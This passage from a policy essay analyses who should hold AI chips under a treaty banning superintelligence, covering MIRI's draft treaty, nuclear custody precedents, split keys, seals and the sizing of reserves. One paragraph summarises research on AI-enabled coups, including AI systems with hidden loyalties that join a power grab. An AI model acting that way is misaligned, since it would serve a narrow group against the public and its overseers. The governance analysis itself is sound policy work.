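Private custody would change the least. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a large data centre could stay where it is, under the same owner, with inspectors watching it. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Other American industries already have permanent inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two in every commercial nuclear power plant, and slaughterhouses can't operate without federal inspectors on site.

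Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a private company would be the least likely to run an AI project powerful enough to dominate the world, because its government could watch it and take it over. But a government could also take over a company's chips to break the ban, and companies have no armies to stop it. In a crisis, private custody can therefore turn into state custody.

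If each state guards its own chips, no state has to trust foreign guards with them. But a Chinese inspector in Virginia could report that American soldiers had entered a sealed hall and still be unable to keep them out. Control of the chips would also pass to the next government, whether it took power through an election or a coup.

Under joint custody, the chips run only if the United States and China both agree. That is safe for chips held in reserve, but a disagreement would cut off hospitals that rely on the chips. If the chips are on one country's soil, that country could also expel the other's staff. For example, an American president could send the Chinese staff home from a site in Virginia, and then only the locks would stop the United States from using the chips alone.

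An international agency would have no army, and a director who wanted to misuse the chips would need the help of many engineers from different countries. The host government is the greater danger because it controls the roads, the power lines and the police. A neutral country that guarded the chips itself would pose the same danger.

The United States has faced this problem with the nuclear bombs it stores in allied countries. In July 2016 part of the Turkish military attempted a coup. At Incirlik air base, where the United States kept an estimated 50 bombs, the Turkish authorities cut off outside power for about a week and arrested the base's Turkish commander. The bombs had code locks, underground vaults and American guards, and nobody is known to have tried to take them. An AI reserve in a third country would need similar protection, but today's AI chips have no comparable locks.

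### What the MIRI draft gives its two founders

Under MIRI's draft, companies still own their chips, but the United States and China share control of them. The two countries make decisions by consensus in the Executive Council under Article III. Either can veto the technical body's decisions, and together they choose its director-general for a four-year term, renewable once.

The main safeguard, Article VII(3), requires operators to switch off chips whose work inspectors can't verify. Inspectors or approved devices must then keep checking that the chips stay off. Because of the veto, this rule would apply unequally. As the text stands, the United States could apparently veto both an order to switch off an American data centre and a decision to let a Brazilian one restart, while Brazil could veto neither.

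The founders would have other powers over the rest of the members:

- A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, in any member state, needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.
- Nobody may transfer chip-making machines, even between members, without the council's consensus. Either founder could therefore keep a third country from building its own chip industry.
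- The technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives. Other members have no such right.
- The council can amend the treaty without a vote by the other members.

A member that leaves must give up its large clusters and chip-making machines during its one-year notice period. If it does not destroy them, Article XV requires it to move them out of its territory and place them under control that the council approves. If France left, the United States and China would decide who could hold French chips.

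The rule is harder to apply to a founder, because neither Article III nor Article XV suspends a founder's vote once it gives notice. The United States could therefore block every proposed custodian for its own chips, and would then have to destroy them or break the treaty. The draft has no special rule for coups, so plotters who seized power in Washington or Beijing would inherit that country's veto. Other members could still take Protective Actions without a vote.

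Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as realistic because no agreement would work without the two leading AI powers, and a small council can act quickly. The council can also admit more members and invite other states to join its discussions. *Plan A* offers outsiders a similar bargain. According to *Introducing Plan A*, other countries would become "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and receive data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. They would get these benefits for as long as the two main powers chose to provide them.

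One fix would be to bar each founder from voting on inspections of its own sites. Another would be to let inspections go ahead unless members vote to stop them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, stopping a challenge inspection takes a three-quarters vote of the executive council. The United States and China might resist such a rule, since it would expose their most sensitive data centres to inspections they could not block. But without it, the safeguards would be weakest against the two states with the most chips.

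### How a small reserve can become a monopoly

A million H100-equivalents would be 2% of a world stock of 50 million. If the parties destroyed every other chip they had counted, and 1.5% of the original stock remained hidden, that same million would make up 57% of the remaining AI computing power, not counting small lawful clusters. The other 43% would be hidden, probably divided among several owners. The custodian would have far more power over everyone else than the owner of those chips has today.

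Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes how a small group might use this kind of advantage to seize power if it had AI that surpassed the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer systems. The paper argues that the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that they could succeed even in an established democracy. The same people are the most likely to be put in charge of a chip reserve.

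The report identifies three risk factors for a coup. Leaders could replace people with AI workers loyal only to them, AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could gain exclusive access to the most dangerous AI abilities. AI systems trained to obey one person might take part in a coup that soldiers and officials could refuse to join. Custody of most of the world's chips would bring a group much closer to exclusive access.

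A ban that came soon enough would stop models from reaching that level, so the custodian would first have to break the ban by training a stronger one. But existing models could already help a government control its own people. Friedman points out that AI could concentrate power further in China's Party-state. MIRI's draft treaty restricts training and research that lead towards superintelligence, so a government could use inspected chips to watch its citizens without breaking the treaty's main limits.

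Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse centralised data centres, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers, but argue that an unrestrained race would be worse. In such a race, a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and if its makers could control it, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power. A ban would give the world time to design better institutions.

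This reply assumes one project pulls far ahead. Forethought takes that possibility seriously but says nobody knows how fast or how concentrated an intelligence explosion would be. If several companies and countries stayed close together, a race might leave power more evenly divided than a treaty run by two governments would.

The comparison also depends on how long the ban lasts. Suppose a race had a 20% chance of giving a small group permanent control, and a custodian had a fixed chance each year of seizing the reserve and achieving the same result. A 20-year ban would be safer than the race in this respect only if that annual chance were below 1.1%, and a 50-year ban only if it were below 0.45%. The 20% is invented, but for any given risk from a race, a longer ban requires a lower annual chance of seizure.

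Even if MIRI is right about the race, its reply supports a ban but not any particular holder of the chips. States could also ban superintelligence and destroy the declared chips, leaving no official reserve to seize.

A more pessimistic commenter on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* argues that any plan that spreads power widely has a nearly identical version that gives the power to the governments and companies in charge, and that they would always choose that version. A member of the project had already accepted, in reply to an earlier critic, that the United States and China might switch to a more authoritarian version of *Plan A*, but argued that the other proposed plans have the same weakness and that *Plan A* at least leaves advanced AI with more companies in more countries.

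The commenter's argument is weakest where custodians fear each other. The United States would insist on safeguards that prevent China from using the chips alone, and China would insist on the same safeguards against the United States. But neither government has as strong a reason to protect other countries, such as Brazil, or to protect its own citizens from itself, so the safeguards for outsiders and citizens are the most likely to disappear.

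### Whether more members would help

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project designed to prevent any one country from taking control. The project would eventually build superintelligence, which a ban would forbid, but parts of its design could also protect a chip reserve. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would host its data centres, with half the capacity in the United States, and the leaders of all nine would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. Each country would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them.

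The United States would still dominate, with 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The other members together would have at most 48%, so they could never pass anything against American wishes. The proposal leaves China out of the founding group on the assumption that Washington would not accept its inclusion. A ban that relied on Chinese cooperation would need a different division of votes.

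Having more members makes a takeover harder, because if one government becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it. But Forethought also notes that a consortium would have more military and economic power than a single country and might include the whole chip supply chain, so outsiders would find it harder to restrain if its members acted together. Forethought recommends giving outsiders large benefits and credible assurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty. It also wants the first arrangement to expire on a fixed date, so members have to negotiate a new one. For a chip reserve, an expiry date would stop the first custodians from keeping their position by default, provided the chips stayed off during the negotiations.

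### The plan to put atomic energy under one authority

In 1946 the United States proposed international custody of atomic technology, which it alone had mastered. A State Department committee, whose advisers included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, designed the system that spring, and the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. Under his version, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every potentially dangerous atomic activity, starting with the raw material, according to Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*.

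Because a state might seize the authority's plants, Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles across countries so that none had too large a share. A seizure would be a clear sign of warlike intent, and other nations would still have the means to respond.

If a state seized AI chips, dispersed sites would give other countries the same warning, but those countries would have a less useful response. They could answer an atomic threat by building their own bombs, whereas restarting AI development might cause the catastrophe the ban was meant to prevent.

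Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators. *312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a message from Australia's foreign minister to colleagues, records that Baruch's list of offences included seizing a plant that belonged to the authority. Baruch also insisted that no great power should be able to veto its own punishment. Delegates privately called this "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. MIRI's draft keeps the veto, which makes the draft easier for the great powers to accept but harder to enforce against them.

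The Soviet Union responded by proposing to destroy the weapons instead. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that month that the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, had called for an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and to destroy existing stores. The two sides mainly disagreed about which step should come first, since the United States wanted working controls before it gave up its roughly nine bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before controls began. Soviet allies also objected that the authority would be an American-dominated trust.

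The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The failure is weak evidence against international custody, because neither side may have wanted an agreement enough. University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. Still, the dispute over timing could easily return. The United States has seven times as much computing power as China and might again propose to keep its advantage until the controls worked, which China would have good reason to refuse.

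### A power nobody used and a bank nobody has needed

The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, contains a modest version of Baruch's idea. It lets the agency require states to deposit surplus plutonium and other fissile material from projects under its safeguards, but the agency must return the material promptly when the owner needs it for a permitted use. The agency has never used this power. From 1978 to 1982, a group of experts tried to design an international plutonium store, but they couldn't agree on the conditions for returning material. Governments still hold their own plutonium, including roughly 140 tonnes separated from civilian reactor fuel.

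Owners of AI chips would raise the same objection. A company might agree to deposit its chips if it could get them back on request, but then the depot would offer little protection. If getting them back required a vote by rival governments, the company might regard the deposit as confiscation.

The IAEA owns a fuel bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, proposed it in 2006, the agency's board approved it in 2010, and the first uranium arrived in 2019. The bank holds 90 tonnes, enough to run one large reactor for about three years. To buy from it, a country must have lost its normal supply and must meet the agency's safeguards requirements. No country is known to have drawn on it.

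The bank shows that an international agency can own a sensitive stockpile on a small power's territory and write rules for its release in advance. But Kazakhstan would gain little by seizing the uranium, because nobody could make a bomb from it without enriching it much further. A reserve of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be far more tempting.

International custody can also take a long time to set up. The fuel bank took 13 years to go from proposal to first delivery, and it needed transit agreements with Russia and China because Kazakhstan is landlocked. MIRI's draft gives states 120 days to bring their large clusters into monitored facilities. Even if an agency eventually took over the chips, companies or states would have to hold them in the meantime.

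### Dividing the keys

A treaty can divide control by requiring several parties to approve a restart. Suppose each key holder has a 1% chance per year of falling under the lasting control of someone who would misuse the key. Over 20 years, each holder's chance is 18%. If the holders' risks are independent, the chance that enough of them fall under such control to approve a restart depends on how many approvals the treaty requires.

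| Who can use the switch | Chance of misuse within 20 years |
|---|---|
| One holder alone | 18% |
| Either of two | 33% |
| Only both of two together | 3% |
| Any one of nine | 84% |
| Any three of nine | 22% |
| Any six of nine | 0.2% |

Starting the chips should therefore need many keys and stopping them fewer, because a wrongful shutdown does less harm than a wrongful restart. One proposal for pooling the world's AI chips under an international body would let about 30% of the members together shut them down. Giving every member its own off switch would be riskier, since one of them would probably misuse it.

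The low figures are optimistic because a war or a panic about a secret project could change several governments' minds at once. Requiring six keys would also let any four of the nine countries block a lawful restart.

Keys to the chips are useful only if the locks are hard to break. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developers would need two to five years to build chip controls that could resist a capable state worried about getting caught, though weaker versions might take months. They think engineers could fit such controls to existing chips in one to two years if inspectors were already tracking the chips. Until then, each party could put its own lock on the doors and power switches, which would stop a dishonest manager but would not keep out an army.

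Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that some devices for checking on chips could also switch them off. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutoff. Otherwise, whoever ran the inspections could shut down a rival's economy.

### Storing the parts separately

The parties could make a reserve harder to use if seized by storing essential parts separately, such as the processor boards in one country and the fast network switches in another. A government that seized the boards could still run single servers if it had the other server parts, but it could not quickly connect thousands of chips for a large training run.

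This works only for parts that are hard to replace. A state could easily buy power supplies and ordinary cables, but few companies make the fastest switches. The parties would also have to prevent a state from stockpiling spares. There is little public evidence about how long a capable state would need to improvise replacements.

Separate storage would also slow a lawful restart. In Gan's model, described earlier, a one-month delay in restarting cuts about four months from the period in which the threat to restart can deter cheating. Separate storage therefore suits a reserve meant for a lawful reversal of the ban better than one meant for responding to cheating.

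### Watching chips that are switched off

Inspectors can confirm that a chip is off much more easily than they can confirm that a running chip is doing only permitted work. A chip that is switched off uses no electricity. In a hall where everything is off, a meter on the power line could detect a single eight-chip server, which draws about 10 kilowatts at full load. In a hall of 100,000 chips where half are running lawfully, a meter with an error of 0.5% could miss about 250 extra chips. The custodian should therefore store switched-off chips in separate buildings with no spare power supply.

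The IAEA already monitors idle equipment and stored material with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals, according to its figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. If the parties kept 5 million chips at 32 to a rack, sealing every rack would take about 156,000 seals, nearly seven times the IAEA's figure. Sealing whole halls would be more practical, since fifty halls could hold the same chips. Inspectors could open a random sample of racks to check that nobody had replaced the contents.

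Seals on stored chips can reveal a seizure but can't prevent it. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea let inspectors seal and monitor about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for roughly five bombs. In December 2002 it broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. Other governments knew almost immediately but did not stop it, and North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb less than four years later. Under its 2015 nuclear deal, Iran stored about 13,000 centrifuges under IAEA monitoring. After the United States left the deal, Iran expanded its enrichment again, and in 2022 it removed 27 of the agency's cameras.

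Seals therefore work best against secret cheating, or where other governments are ready to act as soon as someone breaks them. Governments would have less time to respond with chips than they had with North Korea's fuel rods, because chips need no chemical processing before use.

Running chips are harder to monitor. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues described six largely independent methods for checking large-scale AI work:

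- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, but they work less well if cheating takes only a few loyal helpers. According to the paper, states could probably get around the technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress. *Introducing Plan A*, written a year later, estimates that the monitoring devices for its data centres would be ready in one to two years.

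If a ban began before such devices were ready, a strict reading of Article VII(3) could force the parties to shut down many chips. They would lose much of the chips' present value, which was their main reason for keeping them. They could reduce the loss by running as many chips as they had inspectors and tested devices for, and sealing the rest until they had more.

### Spreading the sites and publishing the results

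If the parties divided a reserve equally among ten sites, a rebellious general or company that seized one would get only a tenth of the chips. But if all ten sites were in the same country, its government could seize them together. Spreading the sites across countries also protects against governments, though in Forethought's project the United States could still seize half of the computing capacity without leaving its own territory.

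Spreading the chips across more sites makes inspection more expensive, because every site needs guards, cameras and inspectors. MIRI's draft discourages states from using too many locations and lets the technical body order them to consolidate. Fewer sites are also easier to disable in an emergency. A few dozen large sites in several countries would be a reasonable compromise for a reserve, although the chips that serve customers would probably have to stay near their current power supplies.

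Public audits protect the people whom the custodians might ignore. Split keys would not stop the United States and China from using the reserve for something forbidden if both wanted to, since they could agree to turn both keys. An audit that published the number of chips, the results of seal checks and the power use of each sealed hall would let other governments and citizens notice if something had changed. The IAEA publishes detailed reports despite its duty to protect industrial secrets. MIRI's draft allows the director-general to release details of model tests if this may reduce the risk of extinction, but it does not require regular public reports on the chips.

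Somebody still has to interpret the results. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that in *Plan A*'s own failure scenarios, the monitoring works, but officials explain the warnings away. For sealed chips, the parties could make that harder by writing the response into the treaty. If the power reading in a sealed hall rose above a fixed level, or if inspectors lost access for more than a day, the custodian would have to cut the power and admit inspectors from countries outside the council. A host state could still refuse, but it would have to do so openly.

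## How much to keep, and in what order to destroy

A small chip reserve tempts its guards less than a large one, but it is also less useful against a state with hidden chips. If the parties keep a reserve so that they can restart development in response to cheating, it must have at least as many chips as the hidden project, because a smaller reserve would probably lose the race. It must also be small enough that a thief who seized all of it would need longer to build a forbidden system than other governments would need to stop the attempt.

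### The floor and the ceiling

Floor = hidden share × original stock

Ceiling = FLOP in a dangerous run ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × time governments need)

The original stock here is the 50 million H100-equivalents estimated for the end of 2026, which may be low. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that just over 60 very large sites had about 12 million in July, or 27% of the world's deployed capacity, which implies a world total of 44 million. But the 12 million may include chips at sites still under construction.

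If 1.5% of the stock is hidden, the floor is 750,000 chips. If a dangerous run takes 10^27 FLOP, each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, and governments need a year to act, the ceiling is about 32,000 chips. The floor is more than 23 times the ceiling, so no reserve can satisfy both.

Both limits can be met only if less than about 0.06% of the stock, or one chip in 1,600, is hidden. Inspectors would have to find 96% of the chips that *Plan A* expects them to miss. In late 2025, the stock was 20 million H100-equivalents. The hidden stock would have been 300,000, enough to finish the run in 39 days, and both limits could have been met with up to 0.16% hidden. The condition becomes harder to meet each year as the stock grows.

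Better estimates would not remove the conflict, because a restart reserve is safe to keep mainly when governments have little need for it. A reserve as large as the hidden stock can train the same system in the same time. If that takes less than a year, the reserve is too dangerous to keep. If it takes more than a year, governments have time to find the hidden project and stop it, so they have much less need to race it.

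The floor is also too low because governments would start later than a hidden project. A hidden project with 750,000 chips would finish in 15 days. If governments discovered it halfway through and restarted that same day, they would need 1.5 million chips just to finish at the same time.

| FLOP in a dangerous run | Time for 750,000 hidden chips | Ceiling on the reserve | Highest compatible hidden share |
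|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 1.5 days | 3,200 | 0.006% |
| 10^27 | 15 days | 32,000 | 0.06% |
| 10^28 | 5 months | 320,000 | 0.6% |
| 10^29 | 4 years | 3.2 million | 6% |

With 1.5% hidden, the floor and the ceiling are both about 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP, nearly 50 times the Grok 4 run. Nobody knows whether superintelligence would take more or less than that. The table also leaves out the computation used for research. If experiments and failed runs used nine times as much computation as the final run, the ceiling would be ten times as high, as in the next row down.

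Governments could keep more chips if they could respond faster. If they could reliably stop a thief within a month, the ceiling for a 10^27 FLOP run would be 380,000 chips. If they could do so within two weeks, it would be 830,000, which is above the floor. Aircraft can reach a data centre within two weeks, but a cabinet may take longer to decide to send them. The target in the proposal modelled on the Iran deal is a breakout time of two to three years, which would lower the ceiling to between 11,000 and 16,000 chips.

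Better algorithms also lower the ceiling. If they keep improving at the historical rate of threefold a year, a ceiling of 32,000 chips would fall to 130 after five years and to less than one after ten. If a research ban held the gain to 16-fold over ten years, the ceiling would still fall by 24% a year, to 8,000 chips after five years and 2,000 after ten.

Somebody would have to notice these gains. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests that an expert panel meet regularly to revise limits on computation. The panel would give models a broad set of tests and tighten the limits when a model reached a given score with less computation than earlier models needed. Under a strict ban, the panel would see only small, approved training runs, so it could easily miss a method that a secret project had found.

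### Where the ceiling gives little protection

A ceiling on the reserve does little to slow a state that already owns the hidden chips. The table shows how long a 10^27 FLOP run would take if a state could connect all its chips.

| Declared chips the state seizes | If it has no hidden chips | If it has 750,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.3 days | 2 days |
| 750,000 | 15 days | 8 days |
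| 100,000 | 116 days | 14 days |
| 32,000 | 1 year | 15 days |
| None | No run | 15 days |

Destroying the last 32,000 declared chips would delay this state by less than a day, while finding half of its hidden chips would delay it by two weeks. Once the declared stock is well below the hidden one, governments gain more from searching for hidden chips than from destroying more declared ones. The ceiling still matters against a rebellious general, a company, or a government that declared its chips honestly and later changed its mind.

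It also applies to each possible thief separately. If 24 countries each held 32,000 chips, none could finish the run alone in under a year, yet together they would have slightly more chips than the hidden project. This satisfies both limits on paper, but in practice the 24 governments would have to agree to restart, then move their chips to one place or train one model across 24 distant sites, all within 15 days. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into methods of spreading training across sites outside monitored facilities, because a cheat could use those methods too.

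### A reserve for civilian use

Chips kept only for civilian use don't have to match the hidden stock, so only the ceiling applies to them. The same is true of chips that would run existing models to defend against a cheat. The 13,000 H100s estimated earlier for a large programme of software checks would fit under a ceiling of 32,000.

Most present uses of AI would not fit under a ceiling of 32,000 chips. At 250 tokens per second each, those chips could produce about 690 tokens a day for each of a billion people, or roughly a page of text. That might preserve some medical and scientific services, but it would end the AI industry in its present form. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, already has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, 46 times the ceiling. It could finish in eight days a training run that would take 32,000 chips about a year.

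The parties could keep more chips if a thief had to do other work before using them, such as breaking locks or replacing slow cables. But this work would have to take most of the year to raise the ceiling much. If it took six months, the thief would have six months left for the training run, and the ceiling would rise only to 64,000 chips. If it took eleven months, the ceiling would rise to 380,000. Nobody has built locks known to keep out a determined state for that long.

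Most published caps limit individual models rather than the total stock of chips. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes adjustable limits of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any model's output and 10^20 FLOP per second on the speed at which a model runs. The speed limit equals about 100,000 H100s, which could reach the computation limit in 116 days. Aguirre would rely mainly on hardware controls, under which chips would connect only to approved chips and stop after a fixed amount of work unless they received a new licence.

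The closest thing to a published minimum is *Plan A*'s cold storage of pre-deal chips. For the United States today, that would mean storing about 36 million chips, more than a thousand times the ceiling.

### Stopping production first

Destroying chips achieves little while factories keep making them. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 2 million H100s, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. At that rate, Broadcom alone could replace a reserve of 32,000 H100-equivalents in about a day and a half.

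The industry makes about 7.5 million H100-equivalents a quarter. If governments took two years to shred 50 million, they would destroy 6.25 million a quarter, and the stock would still grow by more than a million a quarter. The gap would widen quickly, since quarterly output has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* also reports. If that growth continued, shredders that could keep pace with today's output could handle only about 40% of output a year from now.

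The production cap in Article VI(7) of MIRI's draft would allow replacement of old chips and modest growth in approved uses. But the Executive Council doesn't have to set a cap, and because it acts only by consensus, either the United States or China could block one. The draft does require factories that inspectors can't track to stop making AI chips until tracking works. Negotiators could extend that default to all factories, allowing no production until the council approved a quota.

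Scher and colleagues also consider banning all new AI chips if monitoring proves infeasible. Fewer chips could then go missing, but the world would lose the use of the new ones. Inspectors would still have to visit the factories to check that they made only other kinds of chips or were being dismantled.

A quota has to count computing power instead of chips. The number of chips Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% between its second and third quarters, but their total computing capacity doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. A quota also needs enforcement, and Al Ramiah and colleagues propose supporting production limits with chip licences and supply-chain audits.

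The quota for a small reserve would be tiny. If 5% to 9% of 32,000 chips failed each year, factories would need to make 1,600 to 2,900 replacements a year. A standard wafer holds about 60 processors the size of an H100's, so about 50 good wafers a year would be enough. No commercial AI chip factory could stay in business on so small an order. The parties could instead make spares before closing the factories, but a thief could use the spares too, and a 20-year supply, at a 5% annual failure rate, would double the reserve.

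### Four orders of destruction

Once production has stopped, the parties can cut the stock in several ways, and they can combine them.

| Order | What triggers the next cut | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off first, destroy later | A fixed date, unless inspectors can verify the chips by then | Governments postpone the date |
| Newest or training-capable chips first | The date of sale or the speed of the connections | Owners find chips just outside the definition |
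| Tranches tied to inspections | A lower estimate of the hidden stock | The estimate stops falling |
| Let the stock wear out | Each chip's failure | The danger falls too slowly |

Switching off comes first because operators can cut the power to a data centre in a day, while shredding the world's stock of chips could take one to three years. The draft's switch-off rule sets no date for destroying the chips. Since retrofitting monitoring controls might take one to two years, a natural deadline would be two years after the switch-off. Any chip without working controls by then would be shredded. Governments easily extend such deadlines, as they did with the smallpox stocks, and a state can break the seals on its chips until they are destroyed.

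Starting with the largest sites would remove the most capacity with the fewest inspectors. The five largest that Epoch AI lists have nearly 5 million H100-equivalents, about a tenth of the world's stock, but all five are in the United States. Epoch AI puts one of China's largest sites, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The US government would see a rule based on size as a demand to disarm first, even though a site like Horinger is also over the ceiling, at three times the limit.

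Destroying the newest chips first would also cut the stock quickly. The world had about 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, so destroying everything sold since then would remove around 87% of the capacity. Sales records for the newer chips are recent, and the older chips use more electricity for the same work, which makes a large cluster of them harder to hide. But owners would lose their most valuable hardware, and the remaining 7 million H100-equivalents would still be 200 times the ceiling.

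A rule based on training ability is harder to write, because the same chip can train a model or run one, depending mostly on its connections to other chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips with fast connections. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections, and the United States banned those too in October 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times what MIRI's draft would allow. A treaty that spared chips with slow connections would invite chipmakers to design around it in the same way, so inspectors would need the power to tighten the definition without reopening the treaty.

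Exceptions for sensitive sites would create another gap. Scher and colleagues would watch former frontier training sites most closely and allow less intrusive inspection at military and intelligence sites. If chips at the former training sites were also destroyed first, a state would have good reason to move its best chips into military buildings.

Tying each tranche to inspection results lets the parties destroy more chips as trust grows. Suppose the stock is 50 million chips and the parties always keep twice the highest plausible number of hidden chips. If that number is 5% of the stock, they keep 5 million, and if inspectors lower it to 1.5%, they keep 1.5 million. But a 1% error in old production records is 500,000 chips. Unless inspectors found another way to rule out a hidden stock of that size, the cuts would stop with 1 million chips left, far above the ceiling.

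Governments could also draw opposite conclusions from bad news from inspectors. If inspectors found a hidden warehouse, governments that wanted a restart reserve would ask to keep more chips, while those worried about seizure would ask to destroy more, since inspections had just proved unreliable. The treaty has to settle in advance which response applies. Otherwise, a state that wanted to keep its chips could stop the process by arousing suspicion or obstructing inspectors.

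Letting the stock wear out requires the least from governments but would take far too long to reach the ceiling. If 9% of the chips failed each year, the stock would take 78 years to fall from 50 million to 32,000, and at 5% it would take more than 140. This method makes more sense for maintaining a small reserve after the large cuts. Even then, a 9% annual loss would offset better algorithms only if they improved by less than about 10% a year. If algorithms improved 16-fold over ten years, the parties would also have to destroy about 17% of the working chips every year, and the hospitals and laboratories using them would object each time.
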